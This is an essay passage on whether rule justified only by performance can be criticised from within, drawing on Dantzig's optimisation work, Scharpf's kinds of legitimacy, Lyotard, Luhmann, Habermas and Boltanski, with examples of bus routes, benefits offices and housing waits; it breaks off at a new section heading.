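# Whether a Future Justified Only by System Performance Can Be Questioned from Within, and What That Means for Technocratic Legitimacy

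## What performance, technocracy and legitimacy mean

A social order's claim to obedience can rest on its members' consent, on tradition, or on good results. Some social theorists argue that when good results are the only justification left, people inside the order no longer have a standard by which to judge it. The philosophers Jean-François Lyotard and Jürgen Habermas raised earlier versions of this worry. Critics call such rule technocracy. Its defenders answer that people who live well under a system have good reason to accept it. Others look to elections, courts and rights of appeal to keep an independent standard alive. The dispute now extends to decisions that officials and companies hand to artificial intelligence. The philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for rule in which algorithms structure and constrain public decisions.

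In this debate, performance means how well a system scores on the measure people use to judge it. Somebody has to choose that measure, and the choice is unusually easy to see in the early history of mathematical optimisation.

### Optimisation

To optimise is to make a chosen number as large or as small as possible. Phil Tinline's *The Cult of Optimization*, in The Ideas Letter, gives roughly this definition and adds that the optimiser must control the inputs and processes that affect the number. An optimisation problem has a set of possible actions, an objective (the measure to raise or lower) and usually some constraints (conditions any acceptable plan must meet).

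In 1946, colleagues challenged George Dantzig, a mathematician advising the US Air Force Comptroller, to mechanise the planning of deployment, training and supply. Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, recalls that his first model covered the activities open to planners and the resources each would use, but had no objective. Planners had never written one down because they had no practical way to use it. The model could therefore identify feasible plans but not rank them. Senior officers used ad hoc ground rules to choose among them.

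Dantzig illustrates the difficulty with 70 men and 70 jobs. He leaves open what would make one assignment better than another; suppose it is cost. Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of giving man i job j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if he gets that job and 0 if he does not. The problem is then to

minimise Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every man i and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every job j.

Each of the 4,900 pairings of a man with a job is a possible action, the 140 equations are the constraints, and the total cost is the objective. Without the objective, there are 70! permissible assignments, more than 10¹⁰⁰, and no reason to prefer any of them. In mid-1947 Dantzig decided that the objective had to be explicit. That summer he proposed the simplex method, which finds the best plan without inspecting all the others. By 1981 a computer could use it to solve the 70-job problem in about a second.

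He introduced the practice of setting explicit goals where planners had relied on ground rules, though he did not invent the objective function, and a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) warns against crediting him with it. He thought explicit goals mattered a good deal because without them, he wrote, people mistake means for ends. A Navy man asked how to win the war will say battleships, an Air Force general will say bombers, and soon building bombers becomes a goal with ground rules of its own. This counts against the familiar picture of optimisation as a way of hiding value judgements behind mathematics. Anyone allowed to read a written objective can at least dispute it, while it is hard to argue with a commander's "mature judgment".

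A written objective can still be the wrong one, as Dantzig (1990) found in *The Diet Problem* when he let a computer choose his meals. In the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight. He limited himself to 1,500 calories a day, gave the computer data on more than 500 foods, and set it to maximise "the feeling of feeling full", which he scored as the weight of a food minus the weight of its water. The optimal diet included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it and every gallon therefore raised the score. After he removed vinegar, the next day's diet contained 200 bouillon cubes. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it.

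Dry weight was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the purpose Dantzig cared about. It was tolerable for ordinary meals but useless for the extreme ones that the computer's search turned up. The limit on salt was also missing, because people had always limited their own salt and nobody had written the constraint down.

Tinline's essay in The Ideas Letter describes the same failure on the scale of a society. He calls the belief that optimising can transform society as a whole "social optimization", and objects that social peace, kindness and the concentration of power have no obvious unit. He says enthusiasts tend to conclude that a goal without a measure is not worth pursuing, but his evidence for that tendency is thin, mainly a remark each from the technology journalist Kevin Kelly and the commentator Matthew Yglesias. He makes a stronger point, taken from the historian Theodore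 Porter, that no government can count everything, so somebody has to decide what to leave out, and that decision is political. Tinline does not want to give up the technique. He points out that Dantzig was a planner for the state, and that a planner can write a strict limit on inequality into the constraints and accept a loss of efficiency.

### Technocracy

Technocracy is rule justified by expertise or technical results rather than by the consent or participation of the ruled. The engineer William H. Smyth coined the word in 1919 for something milder, in which scientists and engineers would be the people's servants. In essays he began publishing the same year, the economist Thorstein Veblen went further, arguing that businessmen did not understand the industrial system they were running and that a "soviet of technicians" should take it over.

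The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0* (2026) traces what became of this proposal. Veblen's small circle had broken up by 1921, when the American economy was booming and few people saw a need for rule by engineers. The idea revived during the Great Depression, when Howard Scott, a self-styled engineer with few credentials, led a committee whose reports on industrial waste made him a celebrity in 1932. The committee split in January 1933, and a rambling radio address later that month turned much of the press against him. His new organisation, Technocracy Incorporated, still had hundreds of thousands of members in the late 1930s, though few were scientists or engineers. It had almost disappeared by the 1950s.

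Scott's followers wanted boards of technical experts to run a few giant state-owned industries, energy vouchers to replace money, and parties and politics to be abolished. Their premise was that everything in the working of a society is measurable. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* points out that it is hard to see how anyone could measure the energy that goes into running a service business. Even if engineers could measure everything, they would be where Dantzig was in late 1946, with an excellent description of what is feasible and no objective. The technocrats could justify ending politics only if measurement could also settle what a society is for, and they had no argument that it could.

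Writers have since applied the word "technocracy" well beyond the movement, including to the European Commission and Singapore. Political parties in trouble have also found technocracy itself useful. The political scientist Sheri Berman, cited in The Brooklyn Rail, observes that hardly anyone would defend oligarchy to an angry public, but that rule by unelected experts causes less offence.

In 2026 the historian Jill Lepore connected the old movement with the present leaders of Silicon Valley in a book about the long history of fantasies of government by machine. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, the book traces a line from the technocrats' belief that only scientists and engineers understand modern industry to today's technology billionaires. In *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, an interview with Kane (2026), Lepore described an "artificial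 state" as one in which people are governed without their consent by machines that belong to corporations with unelected owners. She regards this as partly a fantasy and partly something that people are now building.

Lepore does not think automation alone makes an artificial state. The US government has used tabulating machines for the census since the late nineteenth century and Social Security numbers since the 1930s, and she counts these as ordinary improvements that help a government do its work. In her conversation with Hedges (2026), *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, she says that government by machine came about largely by accident over two centuries, and that a few company heads have pursued it on purpose only in the present century. Consent separates the good cases from the bad. Szalai (2026), in *Rule by automation*, admires Lepore's book but finds its picture of the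 democracy under threat close to sentimental, and far from the experience of a busy, badly paid citizen rushing to vote before the polls close. This criticism is fair, and if existing governments have less real consent than Lepore supposes, they also differ less from rule by machine.

The parallel with the 1930s is loose in other respects. Scott wanted to replace capitalism, while The Brooklyn Rail notes that his supposed heirs want to save it and steer it themselves. They share his conviction that technical progress is too important to leave to voters. Controlling a platform on which everyone depends gives a company power, but not a justification for governing people. The company becomes technocratic when someone offers its results as the reason everyone else should accept its decisions.

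### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the power to make people comply. A mugger and a tax inspector can both take money from an unwilling person, but only the inspector can plausibly say that the person ought to pay. The political scientist Scharpf (1998) says in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* that an argument for legitimacy must establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they go against one's own preferences. This duty matters most when people disagree with a decision, since they hardly need a reason to go along with decisions they would have made anyway.

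Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a ruler or a procedure has this right. Surveys can measure it, but it can differ from actual legitimacy in either direction. A popular leader may have stolen an election, and a fair court may be widely hated. A poll in which most people are content with an automated system is therefore evidence about what they believe, but it takes a further argument to show that they are right.

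Scharpf sorts such arguments using Abraham Lincoln's phrase "government of the people, by the people, for the people". Input legitimacy comes from government *by* the people, when decisions originate in what the governed actually want. Output legitimacy comes from government *for* the people, when decisions serve their common interest and solve problems they could not solve alone or through the market. When a town redraws its bus routes, the new routes have a claim to input legitimacy if residents elected the councillors who drew them up and knew what those councillors planned. The routes also have a claim to output legitimacy if the buses take people where they need to go.

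Scharpf acknowledges weaknesses in both kinds of argument. A majority can be hostile to a minority, so majority support alone does not give the minority a duty to obey; they need some assurance that the majority takes their welfare into account. Seeking consensus avoids this danger but can prevent any effective decision. Output legitimacy includes limits on what a government may do as well as effectiveness, and Scharpf lists among its institutions constitutional rights, an independent judiciary and officials who answer to the electorate. A bus company that achieved perfect punctuality by abandoning the poorest district would do well on its own measure but still have a weak claim to output legitimacy.

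In a later essay in German, Scharpf goes further and gives output legitimacy priority over input legitimacy. He argues that rule exists to achieve what individuals, voluntary cooperation and markets cannot, so results are part of the basic justification for having rulers. He acknowledges that some colleagues already thought ranking the two equally distorted democracy. His argument is a reason for having a government, but it does not follow that whoever produces the best results may govern.

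In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, the political scientist Schmidt (2010) adds a third kind, throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between the input and the output. She asks whether the process is efficient, whether decision-makers can be held responsible for their decisions, whether citizens can get the information, and whether organised groups have access and influence. In the bus example, the council would publish its passenger figures, hear objections from a residents' association and give reasons for its answer. Schmidt concedes that the boundaries between the kinds are blurry. The association's demands might count as throughput when it sits in on the planning and as input when it lobbies from outside. She also calls throughput legitimacy a "performance criterion", as she does output legitimacy. An institution's openness can therefore be scored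 too, and a good score for openness raises the same problem as a good score for punctuality, which is that somebody chose how to measure it.

### Three questions about a system that works

People who argue about technocracy often conflate whether a system works, who may decide what counts as working, and whether anyone can reopen that decision. Scott did so in a sentence quoted in The Brooklyn Rail: "Engineers and mechanics created this civilization, so they will eventually dominate it." Even read generously, as a claim about who ought to rule, it treats competence at making things work as authority to decide what they should be for. Critics can make the opposite mistake of concluding that a system works badly because nobody consented to it.

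The answers are easy to tell apart in the case of Dantzig's diet. The program worked, because vinegar was the best food by the measure and data he had given it. He was entitled to choose the measure, since he would eat the result. He could also revise it every day, until his wife Anne, who had been reading the menus, took the useful ideas from them and put him on her own diet, on which he lost 22 pounds. According to Dantzig, his colleague Ray Fulkerson had thought the experiment crazy because people in their profession solved models "for others to follow, not for ourselves".

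Fulkerson's description usually fits public life, where the people who live under an objective are rarely the people who set it. Their ability to reopen it depends on accountability and contestability. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it and impose consequences. Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a decision and have it changed. Choosing an objective democratically does not guarantee either. Suppose the town votes to judge its buses by punctuality and signs a twenty-year contract on those terms, and the drivers learn to keep time by skipping stops. The buses meet the target the residents chose, but the residents cannot change it until the contract runs out.

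## How good performance comes to justify power

The bus passengers in the last example can still tell a punctual service from a useful one. Lyotard feared that the people who run modern institutions were ceasing to make such distinctions. *The Postmodern Condition* (Lyotard, 1984) describes how efficiency can replace truth and justice, and so come to justify the power of whoever is most efficient. He wrote the book, first published in French in 1979, as a report on the state of knowledge for the Quebec government's council of universities.

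Lyotard is best known for saying that people no longer believe in "metanarratives", the grand stories that once justified science and government, such as the story that knowledge sets humanity free or that all knowledge forms a single meaningful whole. Simons (2022) points out in *Jean-François Lyotard and Postmodern Technoscience* that most of Lyotard's book, *The Postmodern Condition*, concerns what replaced these stories. Laboratories and ministries carried on without the stories but still had to explain why anyone should fund or obey them. They came to justify themselves by "performativity", Lyotard's word for getting the most output from the least input.

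### Three kinds of judgement

Lyotard took the idea of a language game from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A language game is a type of utterance with its own rules, much as chess has rules. "The university is sick" is a description, so a listener can ask whether it is true, while "Give money to the university" is a prescription, so a listener can ask whether it is just. Technology has a third test, efficiency, by which one technical move is better than another if it achieves more or uses less energy.

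Efficiency, truth and justice are independent tests. Closing the philosophy department may be the cheapest way for a university to balance its books, but the saving does not show that the philosophers taught anything false or that it is fair to dismiss them. Lyotard says that the technical criterion "has no relevance for judging what is true or just". He argues that efficiency nevertheless comes to influence both, because people need technology to find out what is true and to carry out what they think is just.

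Performance gains its hold on science through the need for proof. Scientists have to observe a fact before using it as evidence, and because the human senses are weak and unreliable, they need instruments. Instruments cost money, and Lyotard notes that Descartes was already asking for laboratory funds at the end of his *Discourse on Method*. Whoever has the most money therefore has the best chance of being right. During the first industrial revolution, manufacturers discovered that better technology also made them richer, and that they could put part of the proceeds into research that improved it again.

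In law and politics, power comes to seem justified through its success. A government with good information and capable officials can carry out its orders, and people may assume that an order is good because it works.

### The loop

Suppose a benefits office receives money for a computer system that compares claims with tax and bank records. The system finds discrepancies that no clerk would have noticed, and the office can put them in a claimant's file as evidence. The office also gains control over how people make claims, since it decides which records count, what a complete application looks like and how many days a claimant has to explain a discrepancy. Few claimants can produce comparable records, so most refusals stand. The minister tells parliament that the office's decisions are sound because hardly any fail on appeal, and parliament pays for a larger system.

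Lyotard calls the middle part of this loop "context control", which he defines as better performance won at the expense of the people or things around one, here the claimants. The rest of the loop follows from his remark that "reality" supplies both the evidence for scientific claims and the results of laws and promises. Technology gives people mastery over reality, so it improves their chances of winning arguments about the facts and of making their decisions succeed. Each success then helps them obtain more technology.

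He calls power of this kind "self-legitimating" because it justifies science and law by their efficiency, and justifies the efficiency by appealing to science and law. If asked why anyone should trust its rules, the benefits office can answer that they work. If asked how it knows that they work, it can point to its evidence and to the decisions that stood, but its justification for relying on these is again that they work.

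The loop explains which questions scientists ask better than it explains what they find. Money decides which experiments a laboratory can run, but not how they come out, and a rich laboratory may spend heavily on experiments that refute its own theory. Lyotard accepts this, arguing in a later chapter that science advances by looking for counterexamples and inventing new rules of argument, and that efficiency comes afterwards as a bonus. But he also says that fields unable to show a contribution to the system's performance lose their funding. His example is the British University Grants Committee, which took a larger role in productivity, specialisation and building costs around 1970. That shows pressure to economise, but not that any field had to close.

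The step from success to justice is weaker. Lyotard reports a view that an order is more likely to pass for just if it is more likely to be carried out. There is a little truth in this, since a law that nobody can enforce is defective. But being enforceable does not make a law just, and an office that can apply a bad rule to every claimant does more harm than one that often loses claimants' files. Lyotard himself says only that context control "can pass for" a kind of legitimation, so the loop explains how powerful people come to be seen as legitimate.

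The justification also depends on one party controlling the whole process. In the example, the office collects the evidence, sets the terms on which claimants can answer it, and supplies the figures the minister quotes. If a tribunal with its own budget examined a random sample of refusals, including those nobody had appealed, its findings might differ considerably from the minister's statistic.

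Lyotard thought the same change was under way in education. Students, governments and universities now asked whether knowledge was useful rather than whether it was true, and by useful they often meant that they could sell it. Training in engineering is easy to justify on these terms, but training in how to tell just arrangements from unjust ones is harder to justify. If a society trains fewer people to make that distinction, fewer will notice when efficiency has replaced justice.

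### Luhmann on procedures

Lyotard relied for the political half of his account on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose book *Legitimation durch Verfahren* ("Legitimation by Procedure") came out in 1969. Lyotard credits him with the hypothesis that in postindustrial societies the performance of procedures replaces the normative force of laws. On this view, a taxpayer pays because the tax office processed the return in the regular way and the matter is closed, and whether the tax law deserves respect makes little difference.

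Lyotard also takes from Luhmann the argument that a system must reduce the complexity it deals with to make decisions quickly enough. If every message could reach everybody, officials would have so much to consider that they could never decide in time. But officials who ignore what people want risk serious unrest. As Lyotard tells it, Luhmann's solution is for administrative procedures to lead individuals to "want" what the system needs in order to perform well. Officials then don't have to respect people's aspirations when making decisions, because those aspirations will already fit what they decide.

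This is a startling thing for a sociologist to recommend, and it is not quite what Luhmann wrote. In the passage Lyotard quotes in an endnote, Luhmann describes the legitimation of decisions as a learning process that runs through society with as little friction as possible. He asks how the political administration, which is only one part of society, can shape expectations in the rest of it, and answers that much depends on whether it can fit new expectations into existing people and groups without causing serious disturbance. So Luhmann did hold that decisions can reshape what people expect. But in this passage he is explaining how that happens rather than recommending it, and he treats people as they already are as a limit on what an administration can do. For the stronger idea that people come to want what the system needs, Lyotard's next note refers to David Riesman, William H. Whyte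 and Herbert Marcuse, three critics of conformity in modern society.

The claim that procedures replace the authority of law is harder to check because Lyotard cites Luhmann's book without a page number. He then quotes a commentator, Claus Mueller, who says that technocratic legitimation attaches no significance to citizens' beliefs or to morality. The word "performativity" is Lyotard's own.

Rottleuthner, in *A Purified Sociology of Law*, complains that Luhmann intentionally distorts the meaning of familiar words, including "legitimacy". *Systems theory and legal theory*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, explains that political legitimacy, for Luhmann, is the political system's representation of its own unity and does not imply agreement with any founding norms. Scharpf, by contrast, used the word to mean a moral duty to obey decisions one dislikes. When Luhmann says that procedures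 produce legitimacy, he means that courts can get losers to accept verdicts, whatever the parties intended when they went in. He does not mean that the verdicts are right or that the losers have a duty to obey them.

Researchers can test that claim, and it has held up only in part. In *Niklas Luhmanns „Legitimation durch Verfahren“ im Spiegel der Kritik*, the sociologist of law Stefan Machura examined the debate over the book and concluded that Luhmann explained a great deal about procedures but failed to show how a political system can legitimate itself without reference to the content of its decisions. Machura returned to the subject half a century after the book appeared, in *Legitimation durch Verfahren – Was bleibt?*, when he could draw on a body of empirical research. That research indicated that people accept decisions, and the authorities who make them, largely when they find the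 procedure fair, and that the behaviour of individual officials matters a great deal. Machura describes the result as a move from legitimation by procedure to legitimation by *fair* procedure.

This is a difficulty for the idea of a self-legitimating system. If claimants accept a refusal only when they think the office treated them fairly, they are applying a standard that the office cannot simply replace with its clearance rate. The finding is only partly reassuring, because acceptance in this research depends on whether the procedure appears fair, and an office could train its staff to be courteous while leaving a bad rule unchanged.

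### Habermas on technical and practical questions

In Lyotard's account, people who ask whether a decision is just are told that it works. A decade earlier, Habermas had described a different danger, in which nobody asks. His lecture *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies* (1968) separates technical questions from practical ones. Technical questions, such as how to make the buses run on time, concern the best means to a given goal. Practical questions, such as whether a town owes its poorest district a bus, concern which norms people should live by together, norms that they can support or reject with good reasons.

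This rests on a broader distinction between "work", which is any action that applies means to an end, and "interaction", in which two or more people deal with each other under norms they all understand. A carpenter can shape wood without its agreement, but a town council has to justify itself to residents, however skilled it is at scheduling.

Habermas thought that governments had come to treat nearly all their business as work, and he gave a historical explanation. Nineteenth-century capitalism was justified by the fairness of the market, where people supposedly exchanged equal for equal. From the last quarter of that century, states had to intervene more and more to keep the economy stable, and the old justification collapsed. Governments replaced it with a promise of growth, secure jobs and incomes, and a chance to get ahead. Politics then became a matter of preventing breakdowns, "just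 to keep the system going".

Experts can prevent breakdowns without a public debate. A debate might even get in their way, because citizens could start to question the arrangements that make the government's tasks look technical. A government of this kind therefore needs most people to stay out of politics and to accept a reason for doing so. Habermas, following Marcuse, says that science and technology supply that reason. Technical progress seems to follow its own laws and to create tasks that any sensible government would have to carry out. Social interests still determine its direction and pace, but people no longer notice this, and voters can only choose between rival teams of administrators.

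Habermas thought that technocratic thinking hides practical questions more thoroughly than earlier ideologies did because it offers no picture of a good life against which people could judge their circumstances. The ideology of fair exchange did offer a picture of a just society, which workers could compare with their wages. Under technocratic thinking, as *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory* (Oraldi, 2023) summarises it, efficiency becomes the only measure of whether a solution to a human problem is adequate. Habermas nevertheless considered technocratic rule weakly founded, because it satisfies people as consumers and employees but frustrates their interest in taking part in the decisions on which their lives depend.

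The philosopher Andrew Feenberg objects that this division shields technology from criticism. If technical reasoning only connects means with ends, it is neutral, and a critic has no grounds to object to the means. Yet engineers build norms into their designs and take them for granted. A program that schedules buses by adding up minutes of delay gives equal weight to a delay that makes a patient miss dialysis and one that makes a shopper late for a sale, and the programmer may never have thought of this as a moral choice. Oraldi replies that Habermas was wrong to equate technology with technical rationality, but that the distinction can be kept without that equation. That seems right, and it makes Habermas's warning more serious, because practical questions can be hidden in the choice of means as well as in the choice of ends. A council that debates its goals in public but leaves "the technical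 side" to contractors may therefore hand over some of the choices it meant to keep.

In the essays he collected as *Technology and Science as »Ideology«* (1968), Habermas proposed to bring technical control back under the consensus of citizens. Lyotard came to distrust consensus and put his hopes in "paralogy", the invention of moves that change the rules of a game.

### Capitalism and its alternatives

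Both accounts so far tie the rise of performance to capitalism. Simons argues that this misreads Lyotard, who saw capitalism as a late effect of the logic of performance, not its cause. In *The Inhuman* (1988), Lyotard calls capital an effect of "a cosmic process of complexification". In another late text, which he called a fable, the process begins with the formation of stars and planets, passes through the human species and liberal democracy, and continues after the sun dies, in a form that may no longer have a human body. On this reading, the grand stories had held the logic of performance in check, and their decline released it.

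The modest part of this claim is convincing. Dantzig worked out his optimisation methods for an air force, and Howard Scott's technocrats wanted to abolish money and judge industry by its use of energy. The cosmic part does little to explain legitimacy. A blind process may account for the spread of complex systems, but performance can justify power only where somebody offers it as a reason and somebody else could refuse to accept it. Lyotard's account in the 1979 book is also more historical than the fable, since he says there that the desire for wealth first pushed technology towards better performance.

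One of Simons's examples is high-frequency trading, in which programs execute orders in fractions of a second and compete on speed to the point where the speed of light limits them. Simons describes a financial market that once served the ordinary economy and now follows its own logic, with occasional accidents such as the "Flash Crash" of 2010. This is a good example of a measure becoming detached from its purpose, but a weaker example of legitimation, because a trading firm can pursue profit without persuading the public that fast trading is right, unless a legislature proposes to slow it down.

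*System Failure (?)* (2025), a retrospective in the journal Technophany, finds that Lyotard's account of technology has held up better than his pessimism about alternatives. It reads him as claiming that, once the grand stories had ended, nothing was left to oppose the liberal democratic capitalist system. Applying his own method of reading certain events as "signs of history", it argues that several key events have revealed massive fault lines in that system, so nobody can still hold this view. It also finds much of what he wrote about technology's growing influence on social and political life confirmed. It hypothesizes that the signs of failure might at least open up ways of resisting technology's dominance.

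Lyotard was somewhat less bleak in 1979 than this suggests. He did say that any "pure" alternative would end up resembling the system it replaced. But he welcomed the spread of temporary contracts in work, family life and politics because the system tolerated them for their flexibility without entirely controlling them.

A government that claims obedience because of its results is in trouble when the results are bad, but it can fail badly without anyone giving up performance as the test of who should be in charge. Lyotard's notes mention a case from the 1970s in which falling confidence in the state's performance encouraged demands for deregulation. The people who made those demands had lost faith in the state and wanted something that would perform better in its place.

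### What Lyotard concedes, and what he proposes

Lyotard grants that the performance criterion has "advantages" (his quotation marks). It excludes fables and metaphysical arguments, requires clear thinking, and makes people responsible for the rules they use as well as the statements they make under them. Dantzig preferred written objectives to the ground rules of senior officers for much the same reason. An official who must show that a programme works cannot defend it by saying the ministry has always done things this way.

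The last advantage on his list is severity, which he warns may scandalise the reader. By the standard of performance, hardship gives nobody a right to anything. Relieving it is worthwhile only if the system then performs better, or if neglect would make the system unstable. Taken literally, this means that the poorest district's need for a bus is not in itself a reason to provide one. It is hard to judge how much of this is ironic, since on the same page he accuses the decision-makers of arrogance and blindness.

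Lyotard's strongest word for the danger is "terror", which he defines as efficiency gained by removing a player from the game or threatening to do so. The definition is useful even where the word sounds excessive, as it does for a cut in a department's budget, because it raises the question of whether people stopped objecting because they heard a better argument or because they learned that they would lose their place if they continued.

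Lyotard also argues that complete control would defeat itself. Gathering information takes energy, and he recalls Jorge Luis Borges's story of an emperor who wanted a perfectly accurate map and ruined the country because the whole population had to work on it. This is a sound argument against trying to know everything, but it has less force against an administration that needs only to predict most people fairly well. Lyotard's discussion of quantum physics does not answer this objection.

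He expected power to grow through the storage of data, a theme the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy later took up in writing about algorithms. He thought computers could become the ideal instrument for controlling the market system and extending it to knowledge itself. They could also help groups discuss the rules they live under, which they usually lack the information to do well. To bring about the second outcome, he proposed to "give the public free access to the memory and data banks". This would remove the advantage an institution has in the loop when it alone holds the evidence.

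Lyotard's notes give the example of Yverdon, a Swiss town that had voted to buy a computer, due to start operating in 1981, and adopted rules for it. Citizens could consult all the data for a fee. They could see and correct the entries in their own files, about fifty for each person, and complain to the municipal council and, if necessary, the cantonal government. They could also ask which data about them the town had passed on, and to whom. The rights to correct entries and to complain go further than Lyotard's slogan, and without them the right to see an error is of little use.

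Such rights would let a claimant at the benefits office find a wrong bank balance in her file and have it corrected, but not change the rule that treats any discrepancy as grounds for refusal. Under Yverdon's rules, only the municipal council could decide which data to collect, so a resident who objected to a whole category of entry, rather than a mistake in one, still had to persuade the council.

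## The argument that no outside standpoint remains

A resident of Yverdon who objected to a whole category of entry needed a standard that the town's computer did not supply, such as a right to privacy. Some critics of rule by performance fear that people who live under it lose all such standards. Set out in steps, their argument runs:

1. Performance is the only justification for the order. (A claim of fact.)
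2. Judging an order, as opposed to measuring it, takes a standard that does not depend on the order. (A claim of logic.)
3. Where performance is the only justification, the people inside have no standard except the order's own measures of performance. (A claim of fact, though it can look like logic.)
4. Those measures depend on the order, because its rulers choose them. (A claim of fact.)
5. So the people inside cannot judge the order. (This follows from 1 to 4.)
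6. People who cannot judge an order cannot meaningfully consent to it, and rule that rests on technical results without consent is technocratic. (A claim of logic, resting on the meaning of "consent" and "technocratic".)
7. So the order's rule is technocratic. (This follows from 1, 5 and 6.)

The final step relies on very little of the preceding argument. If performance is the only justification for an order, then consent is not one, and the order is technocratic by definition. Steps 2 to 5 support the more alarming claim that people living under a technocracy cannot criticise it. Howard Scott's engineers would have governed without consent, but anyone living under them could still have objected that saving energy is not the point of life.

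The first premise is rarely true of a whole society. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) says that the criteria for governing well have narrowed to efficiency and optimisation, at the expense of legitimacy and the public interest. But narrowing the criteria does not reduce them to one, and the paper itself judges governments by the public interest. The premise fits parts of a government better. According to *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), an AI system that advises officials gets its legitimacy from a promise of efficiency and "scientific" optimisation, not from tradition or a constitution. Even so, the officials it advises hold their posts under a constitution and answer for more than efficiency.

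Step 3 is the weakest because it infers what the ruled are able to think from what rulers offer as a justification. A hospital's managers may defend it only by its survival rates, but its patients can still notice that the staff are unkind to the dying.

The claim that people have no outside standpoint can mean four different things. On the logical reading, they lack an outside standard because a measure cannot justify itself. On the epistemic reading, they have no evidence except what the system gives them. On the psychological reading, the system has formed the wants by which they judge it. On the practical reading, they have no rival to turn to and no way out. Reasoning alone can settle only the logical reading, while the others depend on facts that differ from place to place. A writer who switches between these readings can make a doubtful claim about a particular government seem as certain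 as a point of logic.

### Why a measure cannot justify itself

Suppose a council is choosing between two policies for housing 1,000 applicants. Policy A houses 900 of them in 30 days and the other 100 in 365 days. Policy B houses everyone in 90 days. The mean wait under A is (900 × 30 + 100 × 365) ÷ 1,000 = 63.5 days.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 63.5 days | 90 days | A |
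| Longest wait | 365 days | 90 days | B |
| Housed within 60 days | 900 | 0 | A |
| Housed within 90 days | 900 | 1,000 | B |

The council might try to choose a measure by its results. If it adopts mean wait, it will pick policy A, which does produce the lower mean, and if it adopts longest wait, it will pick policy B, whose longest wait is indeed shorter. Each measure succeeds when judged by its own standard, so these results give the council no reason to prefer one over the other.

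Combining the two only moves the choice. Let the council score each policy as w × mean wait + (1 − w) × longest wait, where w is the weight it gives to the mean and a lower score is better. Policy B scores 90 whatever the weight. Policy A does better if

63.5w + 365(1 − w) < 90, which means w > 275 ÷ 301.5, or about 0.91.

The council now has to decide whether the mean deserves more than 91 per cent of the weight, and it cannot work that out from the waiting times. *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2026) calls a weighted cost function "an implicit preference model", so the weights already contain somebody's preferences. Converting the days into money would not remove them. The paper also warns that two common checks cannot make up for a failure to justify the weights. One is sensitivity analysis, which varies the weights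 to see when the answer changes. Here it would find the 91 per cent threshold but would not show whether the council's weight should be above or below it. The other is Pareto efficiency, which rejects a policy only if an alternative would benefit somebody and harm nobody. Moving from B to A shortens the wait by 60 days for 900 people and lengthens it by 275 days for 100 people, so this check rejects neither policy.

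The council therefore needs some further standard. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on AI impact assessments, describes one way to introduce it. The paper asks assessors to choose a conception of the value at stake, such as equitable distribution, and to explain why it matters in the case at hand. They then break it into measurable elements, check whether these together capture what they meant, and justify the weights. In the housing case, they would want to know who the 100 people are. Policy A may be unjust if those people are wheelchair users waiting for adapted flats, but reasonable if they already have secure homes and would like a bigger garden. A councillor who changes her mind on learning this is using a standard that is not in the table.

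*Culture in the Code* (2026) makes the general point that asking which of two outcomes better reflects human flourishing is a moral and political problem, "not a search problem". It adds that a proxy can displace the value it stood for until the system can recognise nothing else. That is true of a program set to minimise mean wait, which has no information about gardens or wheelchairs, but it does not follow that the same is true of the councillors who run it.

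The difficulty also arises when researchers test whether an AI system pursues what people value. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that researchers cannot score the gap between the system's objective and the true one without first writing the true one down. It adds that if they could measure the gap reliably, they could use the measurement to design a better proxy, and concludes that benchmarks for complex cases are circular. But people can often see a gap they cannot score. Dantzig, for example, could tell without a better formula that 500 gallons of vinegar did not belong in a diet.

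The logical reading is correct, but it does not lead to step 5. It shows that a performance measure needs support from something else. The conclusion that nobody inside can judge follows only if nothing else exists. Someone who defends policy B as fair can be asked why fairness matters, and then asked to justify that answer. Every standard can be questioned this way, including those of democracies, religions and courts. If such questions made judgement impossible, they would make it impossible everywhere, and orders that rest on performance would be no worse off than the rest.

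### Boltanski on reality and the world

People may have standards other than system performance. The French sociologist Boltanski (2011), in *On Critique*, traces the more radical ones to a difference between "reality" and "the world". Reality, in his sense, is the social order as institutions define and stabilise it. It includes job titles, legal categories, examination grades and official statistics, which let people roughly agree on what things are. The world is everything that happens, whether or not anyone has a category for it. It changes constantly and nobody can describe all of it, so events keep occurring that the official categories don't account for.

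Boltanski compares his distinction between reality and the world to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, to which people can attach a probability, and uncertainty, to which they cannot. For example, an insurer's table of house fires belongs to reality, but the world also contains disasters that nobody thought to include in the table.

Some criticism stays within reality. A candidate who complains that an examiner misapplied the marking scheme wants the examiner to apply it properly, and her complaint strengthens the examination's authority. Boltanski calls such checks, which follow established rules, "reality tests". He contrasts them with "existential tests", experiences such as humiliation or injustice that have no official format, so others can easily dismiss the person who reports them as oversensitive or paranoid. His example is the experience of homosexuals, who for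 centuries lived in near secrecy and faced insult. Writers and artists expressed this experience first, a movement later made it public, and eventually the law could recognise a crime of homophobia.

An applicant at the housing office who says a clerk entered the wrong date is asking for a reality test. Another applicant, who says a year in a hostel has made her ashamed to bring friends home, is describing something the waiting-time figures don't measure.

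Boltanski says that everyone is immersed in the world in this sense and that it has nothing transcendent about it, so nobody can use it to judge society impartially from above. A person can therefore have an outside standpoint just by having an experience that the official categories do not cover. But the experience does not settle what anyone should do about it. People can feel humiliated by losing an unfair privilege, so somebody still has to argue that a particular humiliation was an injustice.

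### Rouvroy's three reasons

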